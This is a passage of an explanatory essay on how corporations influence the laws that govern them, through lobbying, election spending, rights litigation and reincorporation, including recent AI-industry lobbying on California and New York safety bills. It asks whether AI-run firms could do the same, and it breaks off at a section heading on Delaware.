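# Corporate political influence over the law that governs corporations, and whether AI-run firms could do the same

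## How a corporation can influence the rules that bind it

Corporate political influence is the effect corporations have on the laws, regulations and court rulings that govern them. Legislatures pass the statutes that allow people to form corporations, and they can tax and restrict corporations. Corporations in turn hire lobbyists, pay for political advertising, sue the governments that regulate them and choose which state's law will govern their internal affairs. The United States has the fullest record of these activities, partly because each state writes its own corporate law and federal law requires firms to report much of their lobbying spending.

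### What a corporation is in law

A corporation is a legal entity, meaning an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Delaware is the legal home of many large American companies. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives every corporation formed there these powers, along with the power to buy and sell property, borrow and lend, appoint officers and agents, and hold shares in other companies, even if its certificate of incorporation, the founding document, doesn't mention them. A corporation formed under this law cannot issue notes to circulate as money or take deposits. Corporate powers in this sense are capacities that the state gives, and they differ from constitutional rights, which limit what the state may do.

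Because a corporation is a legal person separate from its shareholders, it still owes the money it borrowed after all of them have sold their shares. Shareholders also have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors cannot take their houses. A corporation has perpetual life, meaning that it continues until someone dissolves it, unless its certificate sets an end date. It can therefore campaign against the same tax for fifty years, long after an individual campaigner would have retired.

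A corporation can influence the law only through people. Under the Delaware Code, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and the board appoints officers to run the company from day to day. These directors and officers decide whether the company lobbies, and for what. If they take the company beyond its powers, the act usually stands, but a shareholder can ask a court to stop it, the company can sue the officers responsible, and the state's Attorney General can ask a court to halt the unauthorised business or dissolve the company.

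The features of the modern corporation arrived centuries apart. Medieval jurists finished working out its separate legal personality in the fourteenth century, according to Avi-Yonah's *The Cyclical Transformations of the Corporate Form* (2005). For-profit business corporations became established in England and the United States around 1800. Limited liability and general freedom to incorporate followed by around the turn of the twentieth century, as companies began to sell shares to the public. Big companies had already begun to lobby legislators who were still settling the basic terms of the corporate form.

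### Four layers of rules and four routes to them

The rules that bind a corporation fall into four layers, and a company that wants to change a rule has to know which layer the rule is in.

Corporate law covers how a corporation is formed, what it may do and what its managers owe its shareholders. Between 1889 and 1896, New Jersey rewrote its corporate law in ways that made the giant modern company possible. Mitchell (2011), in *Reuven Avi-Yonah's "Citizens United and the Corporate Form"*, attributes the changes to business lobbying and the poor state of New Jersey's treasury.

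Regulation of conduct covers how a business affects everyone else, through rules on safety, tax, pollution, prices and entry into a trade. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a former federal agency, decided which airlines could enter the market. From its creation in 1938 until 1971, it admitted no new trunk carriers.

A third layer of rules governs how corporations take part in politics. Federal law, for example, forbids corporations from giving their own money to candidates.

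Constitutional limits can override any of these. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the Supreme Court held that the federal constitution barred New Hampshire from changing the college's charter on its own, because the state had not reserved the right to do so when it granted the charter. Legislatures responded by reserving that right, and forty-nine states now have clauses that let them amend or repeal corporate charters, according to the law professor Stefan Padfield in *The Silent Role of Corporate Theory* (2013).

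Corporations try to change these rules by four main routes. Lobbying is paid contact with lawmakers or officials that aims to influence legislation, regulation or enforcement. It mainly affects the regulation of conduct, where the rules are very detailed and officials often need information that only the firms have. Reincorporation means moving a company's legal home, but not its business, to another state, whose corporate law then governs it. A threat to reincorporate affects corporate law and very little else, because a chemical plant in Ohio must meet the same pollution limits whether its owner's legal home is Delaware or Texas.

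Election spending takes two legal forms. A contribution goes to a candidate or party, while an independent expenditure supports or opposes a candidate without coordination with any campaign. Both help decide who holds office, so they can affect any rule that legislators write. Most of what firms want from legislators concerns the regulation of conduct, but a candidate they help elect will vote on everything else too. The fourth route is the rights claim, a lawsuit in which the company argues that a rule breaches the constitution. A victory at the constitutional layer removes rules from the layers below. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' independent expenditures, which gave corporations more room to spend on elections. A constitutional victory also lasts longer than a statute, which a legislature can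 repeal the following year, because the ruling stands until the Court changes its mind or the country amends its constitution.

### Three theories of the corporation

Whether a corporation should be allowed to use any of these routes depends partly on what one thinks a corporation is. Avi-Yonah finds that the same three views have recurred since Roman times.

Under the artificial entity theory, also called concession theory, a corporation is created by the state. The Roman jurist Gaius took a similar view, listing the few trades whose members had permission to form one, such as tax farming and gold and silver mining. In the *Dartmouth College* case, Chief Justice Marshall called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". If legislators create corporations for public ends, they have wide latitude over them and can decline to give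 them any political capacity at all.

The aggregate theory treats the corporation as an association of its members. Gindis (2009) places its heyday in the second half of the nineteenth century. A modern version describes the company as a web of private contracts for which the state only supplies default terms. Under this theory, the corporation's political voice belongs to the people behind it, who keep their rights when they pool their money. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations*, a law review article, reports that in most of the cases in which the US Supreme Court extended constitutional rights to corporations, it either treated them as associations or ignored the corporate entity.

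Macey and Strine (2020), a law professor and a former chief justice of Delaware, think the association view gets corporate law backwards. They argue that the whole point of incorporating is to create an entity whose rights and obligations are distinct from those of its creators. Their earlier summary, *Citizens United as Bad Corporate Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), adds that the association view confuses a corporation with a general partnership and is incompatible with limited liability. That view would treat shareholders as separate from the company when creditors seek payment but identical with it when a legislature restricts its speech. This is a strong objection to the association view as a description of corporations, but a weaker one against someone who accepts that corporations are separate entities and says only that people should not lose a right by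 using the corporate form to exercise it.

The real entity theory treats the corporation as an entity separate from both its owners and the state, controlled by its managers, with purposes that may differ from those of any shareholder. Avi-Yonah uses the theory to defend corporate spending on social causes that brings shareholders no return, and the same reasoning would cover political spending. In a passage quoted on the corporate law blog The Race to the Bottom, he calls it the view most favorable to managers, because it shields them from both shareholders and the state. The theory can also support restrictions on that spending, since a legislature might reasonably want to limit the influence on elections of an independent actor that has a great deal of money and no vote.

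Scholars disagree about how much these theories affect what judges decide. Padfield holds that the creature-of-the-state view all but rules out the result in *Citizens United* and that the contractual view is practically necessary to reach it, even though the majority did not discuss theory and Justice Stevens, in dissent, expressly disclaimed any. Mitchell doubts that theory matters so much. He points to a Delaware judge, William Allen, who in one case treated directors as the shareholders' agents and a year later let directors override what most shareholders probably wanted. In Mitchell's account, the two cases raised different practical problems, and Allen used whichever theory kept the system legitimate. Mitchell also reports that Avi-Yonah finds the same real-entity theory in both the majority and the dissent in *Citizens United*, where Padfield sees two opposed theories. When careful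 readers cannot agree which theory a judge held, it is hard to believe that the theory produced the judgment. It seems safer to regard the three theories as arguments that lawyers use once a contest over power has begun.

### Influence and capture

A company influences the rules when it tells a regulator that no factory can meet a new standard by June, and its claim may be true. Regulatory capture, which is worse, is a lasting condition in which a regulator or legislature serves the regulated industry instead of the public purpose it was given.

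The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits from it. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that the state has a power to coerce that no citizen shares, and that industries want to use it. They may want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Cash subsidies are often the least attractive of these, because they draw in new firms that then share the money. For example, the quota on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry as much. Stigler argued that refiners preferred the quota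 because they would have had to split a subsidy with every new refinery. Consumers put up with this because they are many and badly organised. ProMarket (2021) traces that step to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group of producers, each with a lot at stake, can act together far more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little.

Stigler also held that one should deduce the purpose of a law from its effects, and this is where Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, part company with him. On their definition capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

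1. state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A rule's benefit to an industry does not prove that the industry captured its regulator, because nearly every rule benefits somebody. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug testing requirements protect patients, but large firms bear the cost more easily than small innovators do. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but they also drove many small ones out. Neither effect shows who wanted the rule or why. Evidence of motive is not enough either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not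 to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that Olney expected capture. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the best American candidate for a full demonstration of capture, but even there they find action and intent hard to prove. They admit that so high a standard of proof may miss some real cases.

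Regulatory capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, special interests have made a rule less valuable, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one. Industry can also capture a regulator to loosen rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

When the subject is legislation, the first part of the test, identifying the public interest, is the hardest to apply. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. That works when an agency strays from its statute, but if the industry helped write the statute, some other standard is needed.

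### A hard case: the weight of trucks

Truck weight limits in the 1930s show how the test works on a rule that an industry wanted and the public also had reason to want. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and they used state regulation to fight back. Heavy trucks also damage roads, so a legislator with no interest in helping railroads could still have a good reason to vote for a limit.

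Stigler compared the states' truck weight limits in 1932–33. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less), and where more of the highways had a high-quality surface. These three factors explain about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler describes all three as significant, but for six-wheel trucks the estimate for road quality is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

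If states set truck weight limits in the public interest, the limits should depend on what their roads can bear, and the limits for four-wheel trucks partly fit this. But among states with roads of similar quality, limits were lower where railroads had more to fear from trucks. The limits therefore seem to have favored the railroads, though states with short rail hauls may have differed from the others in ways that Stigler did not measure. Texas and Louisiana offer better evidence. Both states capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one. Concern for the roads cannot explain the difference, because the number of stations a truck serves does not change the damage it does to a road.

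Action and intent remain to be shown. Stigler calls the railroads' participation in Texas and Louisiana incontrovertible, but he infers it from the form of the rule, the kind of inference that Carpenter and Moss distrust. The inference is good here because it is hard to think of anyone else who would want such a rule, though letters or draft bills from the railroads would settle it. In the other states, the evidence supports influence but does not prove capture. Even in Texas and Louisiana, the capture may have been weak if the limits saved more in road repairs than they added to freight costs. A railroad that lobbied for a limit its state's roads needed did not capture the regulation, however much it profited.

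People who write about artificial intelligence sometimes cite corporations as proof that law can govern goal-directed entities that are not human. That proof is less convincing if corporations have helped to write the law. Whether AI systems or AI-run firms could do the same depends first on how well each of the four routes works for corporations.

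## Lobbying and the drafting of bills

Lobbying is the most expensive of the four routes for companies that use it regularly. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) estimate that federal lobbying spending was between $3 billion and $3.5 billion a year over the previous decade. In the same period, political action committees (PACs), the funds through which firms and other groups give to candidates, gave $200 million to $250 million a year. Only 766 of 7,646 listed American firms lobbied the federal government in 2017, and those firms had nearly four times the sales of the rest. Of the firms that lobby in one year, 92 percent lobby again in the next.

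### From a draft to a regulation

When a company wants a new tax credit, its lobbyists write a memo or a draft clause and look for a member of Congress who already likes the idea and sits on the relevant committee. The member then introduces a bill, and a committee decides whether to hold hearings, rewrite the text or ignore it. Lobbyists suggest witnesses, supply estimates of costs and jobs, find out how other members plan to vote, and propose amendments.

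Most proposals go no further than the committee. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy proposals through the Congress of 2007–08. Of these, 387 never reached the floor of either chamber, and 45 became law. Some survived in a different bill. For instance, a bill to promote domestic energy production failed, but Congress moved its tax credit for solar power into the 2008 bank bailout, which passed. Lobbyists therefore follow the clause they care about from bill to bill.

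After the president signs a law, an agency usually has to write the detailed regulations. It publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments (which software can now produce in bulk) and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Firms submit data and legal arguments, meet the officials, and help sympathetic legislators ask the agency awkward questions. A clause that a company failed to get out of a statute may still be harmless to the company if the regulation defines the clause's terms narrowly enough.

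Much lobbying aims to block changes to the law, so a successful lobbyist may leave no trace in the statute book. Disclosure law makes only some of this work public. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms must file quarterly reports that list their clients, fees and lobbyists and the bills they lobbied on. The reports don't record what wording the client wanted. The Act counts someone as a lobbyist for a client only if the work takes up more than 20 percent of that person's time and includes more than one contact, a test written for human lobbyists.

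### Why legislators listen

The oldest explanation of lobbying is that interest groups give legislators money in exchange for votes. But neither side could sue if the other broke the bargain, and the sums look too small. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite an estimate that farm groups swung votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving an extra $180, and on the 1990 bill by giving $130. They also point out that PACs give most to legislators who already agree with them, and that think tanks with no money to give get plenty of access.

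Political scientists have more often explained lobbying as persuasion. Lobbyists know things that legislators don't, such as how a rule would affect a factory or how voters in a district would react to it. They share what helps their case, so legislators have to allow for bias. If persuasion were the main purpose, lobbyists should spend most of their time on undecided members, but they spend most of it on allies. A member who only has to vote yes or no can also get advice from party leaders, colleagues, committee reports and constituents.

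Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is a subsidy to legislators, who have too little time and staff to work on every cause they believe in. Suppose a senator cares about rural hospitals, fisheries and solar power, but has the staff to pursue only one of them properly. If the solar industry's lobbyists bring her a draft bill, an analysis of its costs and a list of colleagues who might support it, she will get further on solar for the same effort, and will probably spend more time on it. The lobbyists have changed how she spends her time without changing her opinions or buying her vote.

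This explains why lobbyists focus on legislators who already agree with them, and why groups without money get a hearing if they bring useful work. But Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) includes Matt Yglesias's summary of a more worrying reading of the model by the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Legislators arrive caring about several issues but get help mainly with those that moneyed interests share, so the agenda shifts toward those issues without bribery. The senator in the example may still care about rural hospitals but never introduce a bill on them.

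The three accounts are hard to separate in data, because the same memo can persuade an undecided member and save an ally's staff a week's work. Economists have mostly tested exchange because, as Bombardini and Trebbi acknowledge, records of money are easier to get than records of advice. That focus is not evidence that the exchange model fits better. Hall and Deardorff treat subsidy as a complement to the other two.

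### The tax holiday of 2004

The most famous estimate of the return on lobbying concerns the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which let multinationals bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, compared the tax savings in companies' audited accounts with what the companies had spent on lobbying. They reported a return of more than $220 for each dollar, or 22,000 percent. According to totals reproduced in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 firms spent about $283 million and saved more than $62 billion.

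That division treats the whole tax holiday as the result of lobbying. But Congress had other reasons to pass something like it, as *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) explains. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and the European Union began imposing retaliatory tariffs in March 2004. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and legislators facing an election were looking for a way to use the money.

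Firms also choose whether to lobby and how much, which further inflates the estimated return. A company with $20 billion in foreign profits has more reason to lobby for a tax holiday than one with $20 million, and it will also save more once the holiday passes. Spending and savings would therefore rise together across companies even if lobbying had no effect.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this in two stages. They first estimated how much of each firm's increase in political spending could be explained by its interest in the holiday, then related that amount to the profits the firm brought home. To separate the effect of lobbying from the size of a firm's stake, they used the politics of the member of Congress who had historically received the most from the firm, reasoning that a firm with a conservative ally needs to spend less to win a tax cut. For the median firm, an extra $1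 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings, about a seventh of the earlier figure. They regard this estimate as an upper bound because it leaves out what firms had spent in previous years.

Even the $32 figure is hard to attribute to a firm's own lobbying. The holiday offered every multinational the same rate, however much it lobbied, and a firm's savings depended on how much profit it had abroad. The instrument is also valid only if firms with conservative allies don't differ in other ways that affect how much they bring home, which is a strong assumption.

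*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) looks beyond one statute, comparing the lobbying of every American firm with public accounts in one year with its effective tax rate in the next. It reports that, for the average firm that lobbies, 1 percent more lobbying goes with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. The effect can't extend far beyond small changes, because even at the lower figure a firm with a 30 percent tax rate would eliminate its tax bill by spending 60 percent more on lobbyists. The one-year lag means that the lower tax rate can't have caused the lobbying, but it doesn't rule out that firms hire lobbyists because they are already planning an investment that the tax code favors.

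### How a huge return can come from a tiny effect

Kang's study of energy proposals accounts for selection by modelling the decision to lobby. She grouped the main energy firms into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, renewables) and recorded which of them lobbied for or against each proposal. In her model, each coalition chooses its spending knowing that its rivals will respond. She then estimated how much the spending changed each proposal's chance of becoming law.

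The effect was tiny, 0.05 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. Yet the estimated return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent, because the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to each coalition.

The coal coalition's figures show how both can be true. It spent an average of $291,588 on each proposal it lobbied on, and the average proposal was worth $802 million to it. To break even, the lobbying had to change the odds by

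$291,588 ÷ $802 million ≈ 0.036 percentage points,

or about one chance in 2,750. Kang estimates the coalition's average return at 146 percent. If we ignore the fixed costs of lobbying, a return of that size on the average proposal needs a shift of about 0.09 points, so that a proposal with an 8.4 percent chance of passing would have a chance of about 8.5 percent. Nobody watching Congress would notice the difference.

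The lobbying returned about $2.50 for every dollar spent. If this proposal passes, a journalist who divides $802 million by $291,588 will get $2,750 per dollar. That figure is too high because it counts the full $802 million as a result of the lobbying, although the proposal would almost certainly have passed without it, and leaves out the many proposals on which the coalition spent money and lost.

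Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that Kang's small effects and large values may both be signs that the model is misspecified. The model also predicts that 5.4 percent of the proposals nobody lobbied on would pass, when none did. Other designs find far larger effects. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied the failed climate bill of 2009 and estimated that lobbying cut its chance of enactment by 13 percentage points. But a landmark bill that nearly every large company fought over may well differ from an average energy clause.

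Huneeus and Kim, whose work Bombardini and Trebbi review, studied firms' growth rather than the fate of particular bills. Changes in committee membership in Congress make a firm's local senator more or less useful to it for reasons that have little to do with the firm. Huneeus and Kim used these changes to estimate that 10 percent more lobbying raises a firm's revenue by 3 percent. In their model, lobbying lowers the productivity of the American economy by 22 percent, mainly because it draws capital and workers to politically active but less efficient firms. They don't measure which policies produced the gains, so the 22 percent estimate depends heavily on the model.

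### The advantage of saying no

Lobbying seems to work better for blocking proposals than for passing them. Kang estimates that a coalition that spends $3 million unopposed can raise a proposal's chance of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points, but can lower it by up to 1.2. The second estimate is imprecise, though, and the asymmetry disappears when she changes the formula that links spending to passage. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* also reports that, in the study of the 2009 climate bill, lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain.

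Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki, Kimball and Leech (2009) interviewed lobbyists and other advocates on 98 randomly chosen issues and followed each issue for four years. They found that lobbying generally had a very small effect. Having more resources than the other side was only modestly associated with success, and only for groups defending existing policy. Kang summarises their reasons. Attention is scarce, so advocates of change struggle to get anyone interested. A new policy has to survive every committee, both chambers and the president, whereas an opponent has to block it only once. Opponents can also say that nobody knows what the change will do.

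Money still matters even if the better-funded side wins mainly when it defends the status quo, because a new law becomes part of the status quo. The truck weight limits of the 1930s were once proposals, but after they passed, the railroads that gained from them needed only to prevent repeal.

### Why so little money?

Companies spend surprisingly little if returns are so high. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) examines this puzzle, which the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972, for campaign contributions rather than lobbying. In 2000 defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million in a year when commodity loans and price supports came to $22.1 billion. In a normal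 market, returns like these would attract more money until they fell. Yet only 60 percent of the 500 largest American companies had a PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most political contributions are a form of consumption rather than investment. About 21 million Americans gave an average of roughly $115 each, which they can't have expected to earn back, and giving rises with income as spending on other pleasures does. PAC money, too, ultimately comes from individuals. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the popular view that contributions buy legislators' votes. When Ansolabehere and colleagues controlled for the traits of legislators and their constituents, they found little relationship between contributions and votes.

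Bombardini and Trebbi offer a different answer, that interest groups give politicians votes as well as contributions. Farm groups bring roughly 4 million voters, and other groups spend $200 to $400 on campaigns for each vote they win. If we value the farmers' votes at $400 each, the farm groups' return from the 2000 subsidies falls from about $6,000 for each dollar to $13.70.

The puzzle is weaker for lobbying, partly because firms spend so much more on it and partly because the first dollars have the most effect. In Kang's estimates, $1,000 can raise a proposal's chance of enactment by up to 0.005 percentage points and $3 million by up to 0.05, which is ten times the effect for 3,000 times the money. A firm can therefore earn a high average return on lobbying and still lose money on its next dollar. Kang's model assumes that firms stop spending when another dollar would lose money, so it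 isn't evidence that they do.

Two other things probably hold spending down. A company has to build a Washington operation before it gets anything back, and a tax break for a whole industry also benefits firms that did nothing to win it. Still, investors seem to think lobbying is worth something. When Congress tightened lobbying rules in 2007, the shares of firms that lobbied more heavily for their size fell further, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*.

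### Whose preferences become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined whether organized interests win across policy as a whole, which studies of particular bills can't show. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

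The preferences of average citizens seem to affect policy when considered alone. But when Gilens and Page put them into one model with the preferences of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, the estimated effect of average citizens fell to almost nothing (0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups). Business groups had a larger effect than mass-membership groups such as unions. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not call it one.

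Critics focused on the comparison between the rich and the middle. The two groups' preferences are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their effects. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the model tends to understate the middle's influence, and noted that the model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Peter Enns (2015) argued that a government that listened only to the rich would, on most issues, adopt much the same policies as one that listened to the middle.

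Gilens and Page replied that majority support is a crude measure. If 90 percent of the rich and 55 percent of the middle support a proposal, the critics count agreement, though support is much stronger among the rich. Gilens and Page also argued that people who get what they want only when richer people want it too have no influence of their own, and will lose when the two groups disagree. Gilens separately disputed Bashir's simulations.

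The critics are more convincing on the narrow question of who wins when majorities disagree, since 53 to 47 is close to even. But their objections hardly affect the result that matters for lobbying, the effect of interest groups. That result has a different weakness, because Gilens and Page recorded which side each group took but not what it did. Groups may take up causes that are likely to win anyway, the same selection problem that affected the estimates for the tax holiday.

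### When companies write the text

All these studies examine proposals that already exist. Kang says her results don't show what would happen if lobbying were banned, because lobbyists may shape which proposals Congress considers, and the mere presence of powerful groups may keep some proposals off the agenda. The clearest evidence of influence at this earlier stage comes from the text of bills.

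In May 2013 Eric Lipton and Ben Protess of the *New York Times* obtained emails about a House bill on swaps. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a commodity price. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 required banks to move some of their swaps trading out of their federally insured units, and the bill would remove most of that requirement. Lipton and Protess found that Citigroup's recommendations were reflected in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines. The House committee had copied two crucial paragraphs from Citigroup almost word for word, making two words plural. The House passed the bill that October, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2014 Congress put the measure into a spending law that it had to pass to keep the government open.

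This is unusually good evidence of the action and intent that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. It is harder to say whether the change went against the public interest. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had doubted that the original requirement would make banks safer, and a regulator can reach the same view as Citigroup for better reasons.

Interest groups write model bills that state legislators can introduce with hardly any changes. The best-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council, where companies and conservative state legislators write them together. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared bills by computer and found more than 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from models over eight years. More than 2,100 had become law. Some of the models came from liberal groups, so the total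 doesn't measure corporate influence. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that legislators with little staff, time or experience relied most on the Council's models, as one would expect if lobbying is a subsidy. In corporate law, lawyers with corporate clients helped write Delaware's SB 21 of 2025.

### Artificial intelligence as the current case

Lobbying on artificial intelligence has grown very quickly. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 (11 percent) in 2022. The total includes anyone with a single mention in the year, even people who spent most of their time on hospitals or farm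 policy. It misses filings that mention only "energy infrastructure" when the subject is a data centre.

The number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same three years. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Tanglis and O'Grady say that this surge has effectively stifled federal regulation, but they count lobbyists and don't test whether lobbying caused this. Congress has also failed to regulate many things that few people lobby about.

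Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic increased their spending sharply, although Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that they still spent much less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. The industry cares about state legislatures because they have been passing the AI laws. Axios reports that the top priority of TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, was to avoid a jumble of state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed in 2025 to have Congress bar states from regulating AI, and in December President Trump issued an executive order with the same aim.

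Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a non-profit, among its sponsors. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, created a state Frontier Model Division to oversee them, and let the Attorney General seek penalties before any harm had occurred. In July Anthropic asked for several changes, including removing the division and the penalties before harm. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee largely agreed. It removed the division, the perjury clause and most of the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm, and it replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The committee also protected anyone who spent less than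 $10 million on adapting a model, after start-up investors and developers of open-source models had complained that the bill would make them liable for other people's changes to their models.

Wiener said he had accepted reasonable amendments from Anthropic and others. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

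**California's SB 53.** Wiener's next bill began in early 2025 with whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. In July, after experts appointed by Newsom had recommended more transparency, he added a requirement that large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Technology companies had fought audits in other bills as too burdensome, but no published letter like Anthropic's in 2024 ties this change to one company. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California by meeting federal or European standards. The final text grants a small part of that request by allowing the state to accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The largest fine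 is $1 million per violation.

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025. The first text required annual outside audits and protected employees who raised concerns, but the legislature dropped both provisions before passing the bill in June. The version that passed was still tougher than SB 53. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

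Technology companies then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and a super PAC with money from AI investors announced it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress. Hochul proposed bringing the text close to California's, and she signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it the next year. The amended law drops the ban on release, cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hochul kept some provisions that the industry might have wanted removed. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

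The final laws in both states mainly require companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong, and neither requires an outsider to check. Some of the changes can be defended on grounds other than the companies' interest, because few auditors know how to assess a frontier model and courts already understand a duty of "reasonable care." SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

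## Rewriting corporate law by threatening to leave the state

A company that dislikes its state's rules on what managers owe shareholders can adopt another state's rules by moving its legal home there, without persuading any legislators. Legislators know this and sometimes change the rules to keep companies from leaving. Moving a company's legal home doesn't free it from rules on conduct, which apply wherever it does business. An AI developer, for example, can't escape California's SB 53 by moving its legal home to Nevada.

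### Why a company can choose its corporate law

The internal affairs doctrine makes this possible. Under it, courts settle disputes among a company's directors, officers and shareholders by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever it operates. If an Ohio shareholder sued the directors of a Delaware company over a merger in a Los Angeles court, the judge would apply Delaware law to decide what the directors owed her, even if all the company's offices were in California. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that without a single governing law, a company could face conflicting demands. For example, one state could require it to elect the whole board every year while another forbade it.

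The doctrine covers shareholder votes, dividends, directors' duties and the lawsuits that enforce them. Whether a state can limit the election spending of companies formed elsewhere is a separate dispute, now under way in Hawaii and Montana. A few states resist even the core of the doctrine. California applies some of its own shareholder protections to unlisted companies formed elsewhere if most of their business and most of their voting shares are in California. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply the California rule to a Delaware company.

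Moving a company's legal home to another state is cheap. The board proposes the move, the shareholders vote, and the company files papers in both states. A controlling shareholder may decide the vote alone. Tripadvisor shareholders argued that its directors wanted to move to Nevada because directors there are harder to sue, and that judges should therefore check whether the move was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) because the directors weren't trying to avoid any particular lawsuit. Founders who wanted a company with no human owner could look for a state with favorable laws in the same way.

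### What Delaware stands to lose

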